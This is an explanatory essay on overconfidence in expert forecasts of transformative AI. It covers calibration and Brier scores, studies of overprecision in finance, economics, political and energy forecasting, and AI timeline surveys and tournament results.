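# Expert overconfidence in forecasting transformative AI, and how to weigh a distant risk against urgent problems

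## What makes a forecast overconfident?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change civilisation about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) defined the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He meant it to be looser than "human-level AI", because a system that lacked many human abilities would still count if, say, it sped up science enough to remake the economy. Usage varies, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes several levels of social change that AI might cause, some well short of an industrial revolution.

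A forecaster's timeline for transformative AI is a probability distribution over its arrival date, such as perhaps a 10% chance by one year, 50% by a later one, and some chance that it never arrives. Timelines differ by decades. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) contrasts the forecasts of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. In early 2025, Amodei thought the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work, a somewhat different milestone, was 2045.

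The expected arrival date of transformative AI affects what is worth doing now. A doctorate, a book or a new research field takes years to produce results, and Ord expects transformative AI to disrupt plans that mature after it arrives. Someone who expects it in three years should therefore look for quicker work, while someone who is sure it is fifty years away has a good reason to spend this decade on malaria. Forecasts also affect funding. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and wrote that without this view he would not have ranked the risks of AI so high among his organisation's causes. That ranking required only a non-negligible probability, not a particular year, so a forecaster who wrongly said 1% could have distorted the decision as much as one who wrongly said 90%.

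### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated when her probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance should happen. If she gives each of ten events a 90% chance and only six happen, she was overconfident by 30 percentage points.

The Brier score measures how far her forecasts were from what happened. It is the average, over all the events, of the squared difference between the probability she stated and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Each of her six successes adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of her four failures adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, or 0.33 per event. She would have done better, with a score of 0.25, if she had said 50% every time.

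Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if a forecaster can expect her best score by stating what she really believes. The Brier score is proper, and the algebra is short. If an event has a true chance *p* and she states *q*, her expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

Nobody can avoid the first term on the right. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*.

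Nobody ever sees the true chances, of course, so in practice one works with groups of forecasts. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the standard decomposition (with the signs reversed, so that higher scores are better). Put all the forecasts that share a stated probability into one group, and let *f* be the overall frequency with which events happened. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = f(1-f) - \text{resolution} + \text{miscalibration}.$$

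Miscalibration is the average squared gap between what the forecaster stated for a group and how often the events in that group happened. (The usual name for this term is "reliability", which is confusing, since a high value is bad.) Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. It is large when a forecaster can tell the likely events from the unlikely ones. Here are three ways of forecasting the same ten events, with *f*(1 − *f*) = 0.24 throughout:

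| Forecast | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten; six happen | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 60% for all ten; six happen | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five, of which four happen; 40% for five, of which two happen | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The forecaster in the middle row is perfectly calibrated, but we learn almost nothing from her forecasts because she cannot say which six events to expect. Calibration alone is therefore not enough to make a forecast useful. An AI timeline that spread its probability evenly over the next two centuries would be hard to accuse of overconfidence, but it would be nearly useless to anyone choosing a career.

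### Three mistakes with one name

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" for three different errors, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes using the example of a ten-question quiz. A student who thinks he got five answers right, but got three, has overestimated his score. A student who thinks she got the best score in the class, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself. The third error, overprecision, is excessive certainty. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, the group was too sure, even though those twenty underestimated their scores.

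The relevant kind of overconfidence in AI forecasts is overprecision, which here means giving too narrow a range of dates. A forecaster can make this error even if she is modest about her talent and ranks herself below her colleagues.

Overprecision also seems to be the most persistent of the three forms of overconfidence. Moore and Healy had 82 participants at Carnegie Mellon University take eighteen quizzes each and state a probability for every possible score, both their own and that of another participant picked at random. On the hard quizzes, people scored 0.71 out of ten on average and believed they had scored 1.50, but they rated themselves too low relative to others. On the easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores and rated themselves too high relative to others. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy at every level of difficulty, and the ranges in which they had about 90%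 confidence contained the actual score 73% of the time.

The gap was smaller when people knew more. Their 90% ranges contained the correct score 55% of the time before they had seen a quiz and 86% of the time after they had taken it. Trivia scores are very different from technology forecasts, so I would not expect the percentages to carry over. But someone forecasting the 2040s is surely more like a person who has not yet seen the quiz.

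Moore (2022) argues in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* that people are too sure because they overlook many of the ways they could be wrong, which is easy to do when there are many possibilities. A predicted date for transformative AI could be wrong for many reasons. Chip supply could stall, investors could lose patience, a government could halt training, or a new method that nobody expected could arrive.

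### Too sure, too early, too late

Suppose that in December 2026 one forecaster is 95% sure that transformative AI will arrive within three years, and another is 95% sure that it will not arrive for fifty. If it arrives in 2045, the first expected it too soon, the second expected it too late, and both were too sure. If it arrives in 2028, the first was right but may still have been too sure, because one success does not show that his evidence in 2026 justified 95% confidence.

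Directional bias is a different fault, a tendency to miss on one side, such as expecting progress too soon or too late. Either fault can occur without the other. Pooling our two forecasters may roughly cancel their errors, leaving a group with little directional bias even though each member is badly overprecise. A forecaster is biased towards early dates without being overprecise if her 80% ranges contain the true date 80% of the time, as they should, but the event nearly always falls in the later half of the range.

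The remedies also differ, since a biased forecaster needs to shift her dates and an overprecise one needs to widen her range (how far a record of past errors can guide either change is the subject of recalibration). Someone who expects transformative AI within three years would widen his range by putting more probability on later decades, while someone who rules it out for fifty years would put more on the next ten. Expert overconfidence is therefore a reason to doubt the most certain forecasts, not an argument for long timelines. Many forecasts since 2022 have underestimated AI progress.

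### Why one miss proves little

A calibrated forecaster's 90% forecasts should fail one time in ten, so a single failure doesn't refute her, though people tend to treat it as if it did. If her 90% forecasts never failed, she would be underconfident.

Six successes out of ten is much stronger evidence. If each event really had a 90% chance and the events were independent, six or fewer would happen only about 1.3% of the time. Milder overconfidence is harder to detect. Suppose a forecaster's 90% events really happen 80% of the time. She should expect two misses in ten questions, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get two or more misses 26% of the time. The difference is easier to see with seventy questions. A calibrated forecaster would have less than a 5% chance of twelve or more misses, while the overconfident one would have about a 75% chance.

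Finding out which of two forecasters is better takes more questions still. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation from the forecasting platform Metaculus, tested a forecaster who knew every true probability against rivals whose probabilities contained random noise. Over fifty questions, a rival who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect forecaster about 24% of the time. Even with a hundred questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard significance test detected the difference less than half the time. David Aldous reached a similar result in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), where chance affected scores over a hundred questions much more than differences in accuracy did. He calls his model over-simplified, and there is evidence on the other side: superforecasters, whom tournament organisers selected for their high accuracy,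 stayed accurate in later years across hundreds of questions. Detecting skill is possible but takes hundreds of questions, and most experts have never answered that many.

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, which is a poor assumption for AI. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) describes an urn that holds sixty double-headed coins and forty double-tailed ones. Someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times. Before the first toss, the rational probability of heads is 60% for every toss, but either all ten will land heads or none will, so a reasonable forecaster is certain to look miscalibrated. Questions about AI are correlated in a similar way. Whether models will pass some exam, take over some job or write some share of the world's software by 2030 depends on whether progress continues at its current pace, so twenty such questions may provide only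 as much information as a few independent ones.

Dorst concludes more broadly that a bad hit rate does not by itself show unreasonable confidence. A pupil whose teacher gave her an outdated geography textbook will get many answers wrong without having reasoned badly. This distinction matters for judging a forecaster, but it matters less to a funder, who needs to know how often events given a 90% chance actually happen, whether or not the forecaster reasoned well. Dorst accepts that calibration scores are a great guide to how wrong past judgments were.

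### Forecasts that take decades to come due

Someone who forecasts twenty years ahead may retire before learning whether any forecast was right, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at old forecasts because a proper experiment on forecasts of ten years or more would take at least ten years. He found little he could use. Most of the forecasts came without probabilities, so their calibration cannot be tested, and many were too vague to judge. For example, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is not, because nobody can say what would count as such a machine.

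The best-known forecasting tournaments offer little evidence about long-range forecasts. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's large study of geopolitical forecasting, had horizons of one to six months, as Muehlhauser notes. Tetlock had also asked experts some much longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, about nuclear proliferation and national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues could not fully score the 25-year answers until 2022, and some of the questions about nuclear war will stay open until 2097. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), they acknowledge that the samples were small, the probability scale was flawed and the forecasters were in a hurry. The questions were an afterthought because few people in the 1980s and 1990s had expected to find any skill at that range.

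The wait to find out whether a forecast was right harms forecasters as well as the people who study them. Tetlock and colleagues consider feedback on accuracy critical for turning professional knowledge into accurate judgments, and experts forecasting the 2040s get almost none.

We can check whether long-range probabilities are consistent with one another without waiting for the outcome. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, which compounds to 63.4% over a century if the years are independent. Forecasters would be wrong to average the yearly figures, which gives 1% for the century, or to add them, which gives 100%. The same check can reveal inconsistencies in an AI timeline, but a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent can still be far too confident.

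Overconfidence is harder to detect in forecasts of transformative AI than in forecasts about borders or bombs, because transformative AI arrives only once. Tetlock's experts could give probabilities for many countries, so their forecasts could be checked against many outcomes. In 2016, Karnofsky forecast a probability of "at least 10%" that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. If it hasn't arrived by then, that won't count much against his forecast. If it has, he was right to take the possibility seriously, but the outcome won't show whether he should have said 10% or 60%.

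## How overconfident are experts, and how have their long-range technology forecasts turned out?

Psychologists usually measure overprecision by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some number. The questions can be trivia, such as how many eggs farms produce in a year or when the first hot-air balloon flew, two laboratory examples that Graham, Harvey and Payne mention. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues report that these 90% ranges can contain the correct number as little as 50% of the time, citing a 1982 review of the early experiments by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips.

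To learn whether experts are too sure about their own subjects, researchers need professionals who answer the same question many times and whose answers can soon be checked. Finance and economics have many of them.

### Finance chiefs and economists

Between June 2001 and March 2011, researchers at Duke University surveyed American finance executives every quarter. Each executive predicted the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year and gave a range that they thought the return had a 10% chance of falling below and a 10% chance of exceeding. The actual return should therefore have fallen within the range about 80% of the time. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) found that it did so 36% of the time, over more than 13,300 forecasts.

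The 13,300 forecasts cover only forty overlapping outcomes, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return. The decade also included a financial crisis, but even in the calmest quarters the ranges contained the return only 59% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range that wide.

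If returns follow a bell curve, a range that has the right centre but is about a third as wide as it should be will catch the outcome 34% of the time. That is very close to the executives' hit rate of 36%, so we don't need to assume that they were also too optimistic or too pessimistic about the market.

Only 5% to 8% of executives answered a typical survey, and those who did may not represent the profession. Ben-David and colleagues point to similar results from fifty years of surveys of Japanese chief executives. They also found that executives who were overconfident about the stock market were overconfident about their own companies' projects. These executives' companies tended to invest and borrow more, although the data cannot show that overconfidence was the cause.

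Economists do little better. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which dates from 1968, they assign probabilities to ranges for growth, inflation and other indicators, such as growth of 1% to 2%. Campbell and Moore (2024) analysed 16,559 of these forecasts. The economists were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time, The Irish Times (2024) reported, and when they were 100% confident they were right only two-thirds of the time. Campbell and Moore found little sign that the economists were also consistently optimistic, according to a summary in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024).

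Forecasters' overconfidence depends on how far ahead they look. Marco Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed, studied the same survey's forecasts from 1982 to 2022 and described the results on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. The forecasters' stated uncertainty roughly matched their errors in the near term but was too small beyond one year. According to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024), they underestimate how much underlying conditions can change.

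We can't safely assume that trend extends to the 2040s, because the finance chiefs were somewhat less overconfident about average returns over ten years than about the next year's return. This was partly because they widened their long-term ranges when they disagreed with one another. A ten-year average is also easier to predict, since good and bad years partly cancel out.

*Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) attributes the biases in the economists' survey to excessive trust in what each forecaster knows beyond the public data. Expertise may therefore contribute to overconfidence, since specialists have more of this knowledge than others do.

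### Experts who are not overconfident

Weather forecasters are the standard counterexample to expert overconfidence, since their stated chances of rain are well calibrated. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored forecasts from strategic intelligence reports and found that the analysts were, if anything, underconfident. They distinguished what would happen from what wouldn't well enough to justify probabilities closer to 0 and 100 percent than the ones they gave.

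The economists in the survey also had long experience and regular feedback, so a likely difference is the amount of feedback. Weather forecasters see hundreds of results a year on almost the same question, while an economist sees a handful, and one recession can make all of an economist's forecasts wrong at once. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* offers another explanation for the intelligence analysts, that they had to answer for their forecasts. Someone forecasting what technology will exist in 2050 has neither frequent feedback nor that accountability.

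Erev, Wallsten and Budescu raised a more basic objection in 1994, arguing that random error in the numbers people state can look like overconfidence even when the judgments behind those numbers are sound. Suppose a forecaster considers 300 events, a hundred each with a true chance of 20%, 50% and 80%. For every hundred events of one kind, she states the correct figure for sixty and, through random slips, each of the two wrong figures for twenty.

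Of the hundred events to which she gave 80%, sixty really had an 80% chance, twenty had 50% and twenty had 20%. About 62 of them will happen, so she looks overconfident by 18 points. But her forecasts for the hundred events that really had an 80% chance average 62%, which makes her look *under*confident by 18 points. The same set of forecasts gives both results, depending on whether the events are grouped by the chance she stated or by their real chance.

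This objection is a good reason to doubt claims about what goes on in forecasters' heads, but it is less reassuring to anyone who has to use the forecasts. A funder sees only the stated 80%, and events given that chance happen 62% of the time, whatever the cause. The objection also cannot explain the finance chiefs' results. Random errors around a sensible width would have made some ranges too wide and others too narrow, but nearly all were narrower than the historical benchmark. Random error probably does explain part of the economists' gap, especially at the top of the scale, because any error in a stated 100% must be an overestimate.

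The best-supported finding is that experts give ranges that are too narrow. The evidence does not support the broader claim that experts in every field exaggerate their probabilities.

### Bombs and borders, 25 years out

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) found that specialists struggled to forecast better than people from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation on matters such as leadership changes and economic indicators. Tetlock and colleagues say it did not show that experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, despite its reputation for having done so. Accuracy also fell as forecasts reached further ahead. Tetlock later wrote that it "declined toward chance five years out". In the version of his review of long-range forecasting published as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser says he looked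 up the scores and found a smaller decline than he had assumed from hearing that claim. The book could not establish how accurate forecasts are at longer ranges, because only a few of its ten-year forecasts had come due.

For his 25-year forecasts, Tetlock asked small groups (13 people in 1988, then 34 in 1997) how likely each of 21 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked forty questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. He chose slow-moving matters to give the forecasters a fair chance. For comparison, Tetlock and colleagues imagined a forecaster who knew in advance how often such events would happen and gave that rate as the probability for every country. This comparison is demanding, because nobody in 1997 could have known the rate.

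| Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: same figure for every country | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders: same figure for every country | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

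In forecasts 25 years ahead, the proliferation specialists had half the error of the comparison forecaster. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. Border specialists had no advantage over anyone else, and error grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast on border questions as on proliferation questions. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), strengthens the contrast by showing that a government would have done better to follow the proliferation specialists, whatever probability it chose as its threshold for acting on a warning.

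Knowledge helped experts forecast nuclear proliferation but not border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because a few questions may be enough to predict proliferation, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether its leaders believe its existence is under threat, and whether alliances or sanctions could dissuade them. The answers tend to stay the same for decades. It is harder to think of an equally short list for border changes.

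The forecasts were also fairly well calibrated. The miscalibration term in the specialists' Brier score on nuclear questions was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 4.5 percentage points between stated probability and frequency. But good calibration is easy when events are rare. Someone who answered 0% to every nuclear question would have had a gap of only about 8 points, and 65% of all the answers in the study were zero. Forecasts above 50% are a better test. The lowest such forecast on the study's scale was 60%, so a calibrated forecaster would be wrong on at most 40% of them. On nuclear questions, the non-specialists were wrong on 45% of these forecasts and the specialists on 23%.

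All of the nuclear results rest on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and a different history could have reversed some of the rankings. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, while the others gave it 13%. The specialists scored better because no war happened, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out by 2007. Good scores on ordinary questions are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is right to dismiss a catastrophe.

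### Scoring old technology forecasts

Researchers who score old technology forecasts have reported success rates from 14% to 89%, and much of that spread comes from differences in their scoring rules. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the stated horizon on either side. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 would fail if the technology arrived before 2004 or after 2016. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38% to 39% of the time, but those for eleven years or more succeeded only 14% of the time, even though the rule allowed them a wider margin.

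Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got much better results with a different scoring rule. They collected 81 forecasts of the military technology of 2020 from writings of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, meaning that someone in any country had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use. They could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. When Kott and Perconti counted any forecast that pointed to a promising line of research, the figure rose to 89%.

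Most of the failures were about physical things. Thirteen of the 43 forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles scored below one half, compared with two of the 38 about sensing, computing and communications. Kott and Perconti note a similar split in Albright's 2002 study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with under half of the rest. Albright attributed this to computers already getting cheaper and more capable in 1967, a trend that continued.

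We can't learn much about overconfidence from these success rates without probabilities for the forecasts, and Kott and Perconti also removed the caveats. When a writer had said that a technology was possible if research went well, they scored this as a flat statement that it would exist by 2020. A 76% success rate is poor if the writers were certain, but very good if they had only said "perhaps".

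A forecasting record also depends on how hard the questions were, which Muehlhauser's review lists among the main obstacles to learning from such records. Anyone can build a good record from easy predictions, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. Difficulty could be judged by how well a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people would have done at the time, but that comparison is rarely available. A comparison with chance is easier to make for a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente, which Kott and Perconti also cite. In 1981, forecasters predicted which of 18 developments in mental health care would occur within thirty years, and they got 13 right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 5% of the time.

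Muehlhauser adds that forecasters often had little reason to be accurate, since even in the best-known long-range studies nobody involved seems to have checked the forecasts later. He tried to improve the evidence by commissioning a new study from the team behind the 2013 one, but then advised against drawing major conclusions from it. One difficulty was that it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would *first* happen, so a correct statement about conditions in 2000 can be marked wrong because the same conditions already held in 1985.

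### Energy costs

Energy costs avoid most of these difficulties, because a cost is a number that can fall faster or slower than expected, and researchers have often asked experts for a full range as well as a best guess. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks such ranges against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. It also tests simple statistical models that extrapolate past costs, either over time or as production grows.

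The experts' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much less often than the models' ranges did. Both experts and models underestimated progress on five of the six technologies, with middle forecasts higher than the 2019 cost.

The experts' ranges were too narrow as well as too high. The models also tended to overestimate costs, but their ranges included the actual cost far more often. This was partly because the models' middle forecasts were closer, and probably also because their ranges were wider. Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models when forecasting ten technologies to 2030.

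*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from the climate research centre CMCC, describes the limits the researchers saw in their test. No forecast looked more than ten years ahead, the technologies were few and their costs were correlated, and some of the experts' ranges contained the outcome. The test therefore doesn't show that models beat experts everywhere.

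Forecasts for 2050 have sometimes gone out of date within a few years. Wind-energy costs fell far faster than experts had predicted in a 2015 survey. When researchers surveyed experts again in 2020, the predicted costs for 2050 were 50% lower than in the first survey, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021). Batteries are a more extreme case. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks. The overall trend in those forecasts had battery packs reaching about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the market reached that price in 2024.

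Experts may know more about a technology than their cost forecasts suggest. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation needed customising. They then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The experts could describe the technology well but were poor at using that knowledge to forecast costs, especially when the technology was new.

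### Do technology experts expect progress too soon or too late?

Lists of coming breakthroughs suggest that experts expect new technology too soon. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* covers forty technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had picked as breakthroughs. Ten to fifteen years later, only four had passed $10 billion in sales. That is a high threshold, and the magazine did not set it, but by Albright's standard, over 40% of the 1967 forecasts he studied had succeeded.

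However, such lists are almost certain to make forecasters look too optimistic, because they include predicted technologies that failed to appear but omit technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their study and point out that an army can suffer as badly from failing to foresee a weapon as from expecting one that never arrives.

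Cost forecasts are better evidence because they can miss in either direction, and in energy they have mostly been too pessimistic. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) still describes many projections as too pessimistic, particularly for solar power and batteries. The error also appears outside expert surveys. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* notes that most energy-economy models have overestimated the costs of renewables and underestimated how fast they would spread. Fear of looking foolish may be part of the reason. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz in 2021 that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs over ten years, although the cost of solar power had already fallen that much in a decade.

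A forecaster of solar costs in 2015 would therefore have done well to lower her estimates. It is much less clear that the same correction would work elsewhere, or keep working for solar. Meng and colleagues attribute the surprise largely to policies and market forces that changed the whole energy sector, so the five technologies that beat the forecasts are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Gambhir warned that prices might hit a floor, and solar prices rose in early 2021 when polysilicon became expensive. The statistical models' cost forecasts for 2030 were lower than the experts' for modular technologies, which factories make in large numbers, but higher for less modular ones.

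The direction of error also varied by subject in political forecasting. In Tetlock's study, forecasters overstated the spread of nuclear weapons by an average of 6 percentage points at 25 years and understated border changes by 3 points, so a correction learned from one subject would have made their forecasts on the other worse. Correcting for the direction of past errors is worthwhile when a forecaster has a long record on the same quantity and the causes of those errors still hold. Without such a record, the evidence supports widening the range on both sides more than moving the date earlier or later.

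## Have forecasts of AI been too fast or too slow?

Early forecasters expected human-level AI too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). Over a third of the forecasters chose a date 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, regardless of the decade. Experts gave much the same dates as amateurs, and the newer predictions looked a lot like old ones that had already failed.

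Anyone who learned from that record in 2015 would have pushed researchers' dates later. That correction would have been wrong for most forecasts of what AI systems could do in the 2020s, but would have improved some forecasts of how soon people would find them useful.

### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, as the survey's leader explains in the group's *FAQ*. One of the survey's milestones is "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI Impacts Survey* that this is a very high bar because it includes physical work.

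In 2016 the combined forecast gave this milestone a 50% chance by about 2061, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). By 2022 that date had moved only one year, to 2060. It then moved to 2047 in the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

New evidence should move a forecast, so a jump isn't a fault in itself. Repeated movement in one direction is more worrying, because a forecaster who can tell that her date will be earlier next year should move it now. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates across expert surveys. Some of the 2023 jump could also reflect who answered, since AI Impacts had widened its sample from two conferences to six, and answers can differ a good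 deal between conferences. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, and those at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the others and were more certain of them.

The wording of the question matters even more. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every job, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey the combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for tasks. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that outdo people at every task could also do every job, and the date for jobs should not be later. At least one answer must be badly wrong. A possible reason for the gap is that respondents had to estimate dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before answering the question about all jobs, and this may have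 made the obstacles easier to imagine.

Subtler changes also have an effect. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used two forms of timing question. Some respondents gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, while others gave the chance that it would arrive within a given number of years. The second form tends to produce later dates.

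The headline year also depends on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives only three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's points and combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examined how much these steps matter. Adamczewski gave equal weight to the answers about tasks and the answers about occupations to deal with the gap between them. The result was a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, so the middle 60% of the probability spans 55 years.

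Some of the surveys' narrower questions already have answers. In a December 2024 survey, whose results AI Impacts published in 2026, over 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The researchers' median answer was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). An OpenAI model solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

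### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts.

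Four of the outcomes were measures of AI progress. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
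|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the outcomes weren't independent. If an olympiad gold, the least likely of them, guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The right figure for each group lies between these extremes. So the tournament is good evidence that the superforecasters were too sure that AI would progress slowly, and weaker evidence that the experts made the same error.

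The participants expected green technology to advance faster than it did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively. The experts were closer than the superforecasters on AI but further off on green technology, as we would expect if they predicted more progress everywhere.

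Across all 38 questions, experts answering within their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The best and worst groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

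The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run risk deserve more trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. There may be no link, or 38 questions may have been too few to find one among people with such similar accuracy. For now, a funder can't settle an argument about extinction by checking which side forecast the benchmarks more accurately.

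### Forecasts one year ahead

Shorter forecasts have done better. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the AI progress of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 participants. They were mostly junior, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they can't stand in for the profession. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were nevertheless fairly good:

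| Benchmark | Best score at the end of 2024 | Forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

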